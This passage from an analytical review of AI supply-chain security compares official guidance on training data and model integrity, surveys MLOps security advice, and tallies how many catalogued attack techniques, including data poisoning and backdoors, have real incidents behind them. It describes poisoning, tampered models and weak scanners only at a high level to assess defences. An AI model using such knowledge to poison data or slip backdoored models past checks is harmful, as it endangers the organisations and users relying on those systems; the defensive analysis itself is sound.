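National standards bodies had until September 30, 2026 to adopt ETSI's standard, but adoption doesn't oblige companies to follow it. The Estonian listing, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), gives "None" under related directives or regulations. This suggests that a company can't yet rely on the standard to demonstrate compliance with the AI Act. A customer could still make it a contract requirement.

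The NIST document is voluntary for companies. NIST wrote it under President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, but companies can still use the advice.

| Document | Training data | Models | Who must follow it | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSA and partners | Sign originals and revisions; track origin | Seek assurances from the publisher | Nobody | Published May 2025 |
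| Booth and colleagues (NIST) | Look for poisoning; record unknown origins | Restrict access to weights; provide hashes or signatures | No private company | Published July 2024 |
| ETSI | Document public sources; repeat checks after feedback | Publish hashes; rerun evaluations | Companies that agree to it by contract | Adopted December 2025 |
| OWASP | Keep in separate areas with restricted access | Compare weights with an approved hash | Nobody | Updated continuously |
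| AI Act, Article 15 | Measures against poisoning, where appropriate | Measures against tampered pretrained components | Providers of high-risk systems | December 2027 or August 2028 |

### Reviews of recommended practices

Calefato, Lanubile and Quaranta (2024), in *Security Risks and Best Practices of MLOps*, searched for practical advice on securing machine learning pipelines. They found 60 promising results and kept 13, of which 12 were blog posts or other articles that had not been peer reviewed. From these 13 they drew 15 risks and 27 practices and grouped them into eight themes, such as network security and supply chain security. The table lists some of the practices and how many of the 13 sources recommended each.

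| Practice | Sources |
|---|---|
| Monitor models and pipelines | 9 |
| Control access and log activity | 6 |
| Encrypt data | 5 |
| Record where data came from | 1 |
| Encrypt and sign models | 1 |
| Scan software dependencies for known flaws | 1 |

Signing and provenance, which are central to the later official guidance, barely appear. But dependency scanning, one of the most basic checks in software security, also appears only once, so a low count may just mean that the writer was thinking about something else.

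The 13 sources may not be independent either. Two have almost identical titles about "adopting MLSecOps", and two others describe "7 layers" of MLOps security. Calefato and colleagues conclude that understanding of the subject is at an early stage and that it is unclear how far engineers apply the advice.

### How many attack techniques rest on real incidents?

In the January 2026 revision of their survey, Patel and colleagues matched 29 attack techniques to stages of the pipeline. They took most of the techniques from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI. They cite a practical example for 26 of them, but the examples mix real attacks with research demonstrations and red-team exercises, in which a company's own testers play the attacker. Sorting the examples by hand gives roughly this result:

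| Stage | Techniques | With an example | With a real attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design and setup | 6 | 6 | 3–4 |
| Model development and evaluation | 9 | 9 | 3 |
| Operations | 14 | 11 | 2–3 |
| Total | 29 | 26 | 8–10 |

The ranges depend on whether to count the break-in at MathGPT, a maths website, because the intruder seems to have been a security researcher. Either way, the survey lists no real attack for most of the 29 techniques. Patel and colleagues class eight of the techniques as overlapping with conventional attacks, and about half of those have a real case, compared with about a fifth of the 21 specific to machine learning.

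Three of the development-stage techniques have real cases, but these come from only two events, Tay and an episode at VirusTotal, a service that shares suspicious files with antivirus companies. Patel and colleagues write that attackers submitted borderline malware until commercial detectors began to miss new variants. MITRE records only that someone uploaded many altered copies of one ransomware program, and that antivirus products still labelled them as ransomware even though some couldn't run. This may have been an attempt at poisoning, but it isn't evidence that any new malware escaped detection as a result.

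The survey also lists 35 defences and gives "empirical validation" for all but one. Much of this validation shows only that a product or service exists. For cleaning training data, Patel and colleagues cite an Amazon page that explains what data cleansing is. For scanning models, they cite ModelScan, which missed most of the malicious models in Ali and Case's test.

Conventional controls have better evidence. Patel and colleagues cite a study of Microsoft accounts in which multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, reduced the risk of compromise by 99.22%. None of the poisoning defences in the survey has a comparable result from everyday use. But multi-factor authentication would not have stopped the LiteLLM attacker, who had a key that nobody had revoked, or the Ray attackers, who didn't need to log in.

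### Neglect or sensible priorities?

Neither review measured how many companies record the origin of their training data, sign their models or keep an AI bill of materials, which is a list of a system's components. Patel and colleagues mention a project that extracted such lists from 55,997 GitHub repositories. The project shows that outsiders can partly reconstruct these lists, but not that developers keep them.

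Public code offers some evidence that developers neglect the risk. In the unsafe loading code that Nguyen and colleagues found, developers had often left out or turned off an available safeguard, and none of the common patterns checked the model's hash or origin. These checks take so little effort that a tight budget can hardly explain their absence. The survey of people who load models suggests that misplaced trust in labels such as "safe mode" is part of the reason. However, public code includes student projects and experiments, and companies may be more careful with their own products.

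The opposing view is that companies are right to deal with credentials and software dependencies first. All eight intrusions described earlier involved code or credentials, and the evidence for protections against stolen passwords is much better than the evidence for any backdoor detector. Official advice allows this choice, since Booth and colleagues tell organisations to consider risk, cost and feasibility, and ETSI lets operators take the cost of a control into account.

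Each view seems right about different controls. A company can reasonably postpone a backdoor audit that might miss many edited models, but failing to pin a base model by hash looks like neglect. Recording data sources also takes little effort, and it is the hardest precaution to postpone. Model signing can start next year, but a company can't go back and record when it collected a web page that has since changed.

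A good adoption survey would help to settle how common neglect is, as long as its questions covered specific actions, such as whether a company's last deployment checked the model's signature. Almost every company would answer yes to "Do you secure your AI supply chain?" Even accurate answers would show only what companies do, not how well it works. Patel and colleagues cite a study of 100 Indonesian companies that had carried out IT audits, 85% of which reported a lower risk of data breaches. Without a comparison group of similar companies that had no audits, the study can't show how much the audits helped.

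Similarly, official guidance doesn't show how often a recommended control stops an attack. When several agencies and standards bodies recommend protecting the integrity of training data, that is good evidence that specialists agree, although these organisations often cite each other and the same few studies. The agencies' advice to dilute poisoned data with clean data was reasonable expert opinion in May 2025, but it took experiments with known amounts of poisoned data to show how little dilution could help.
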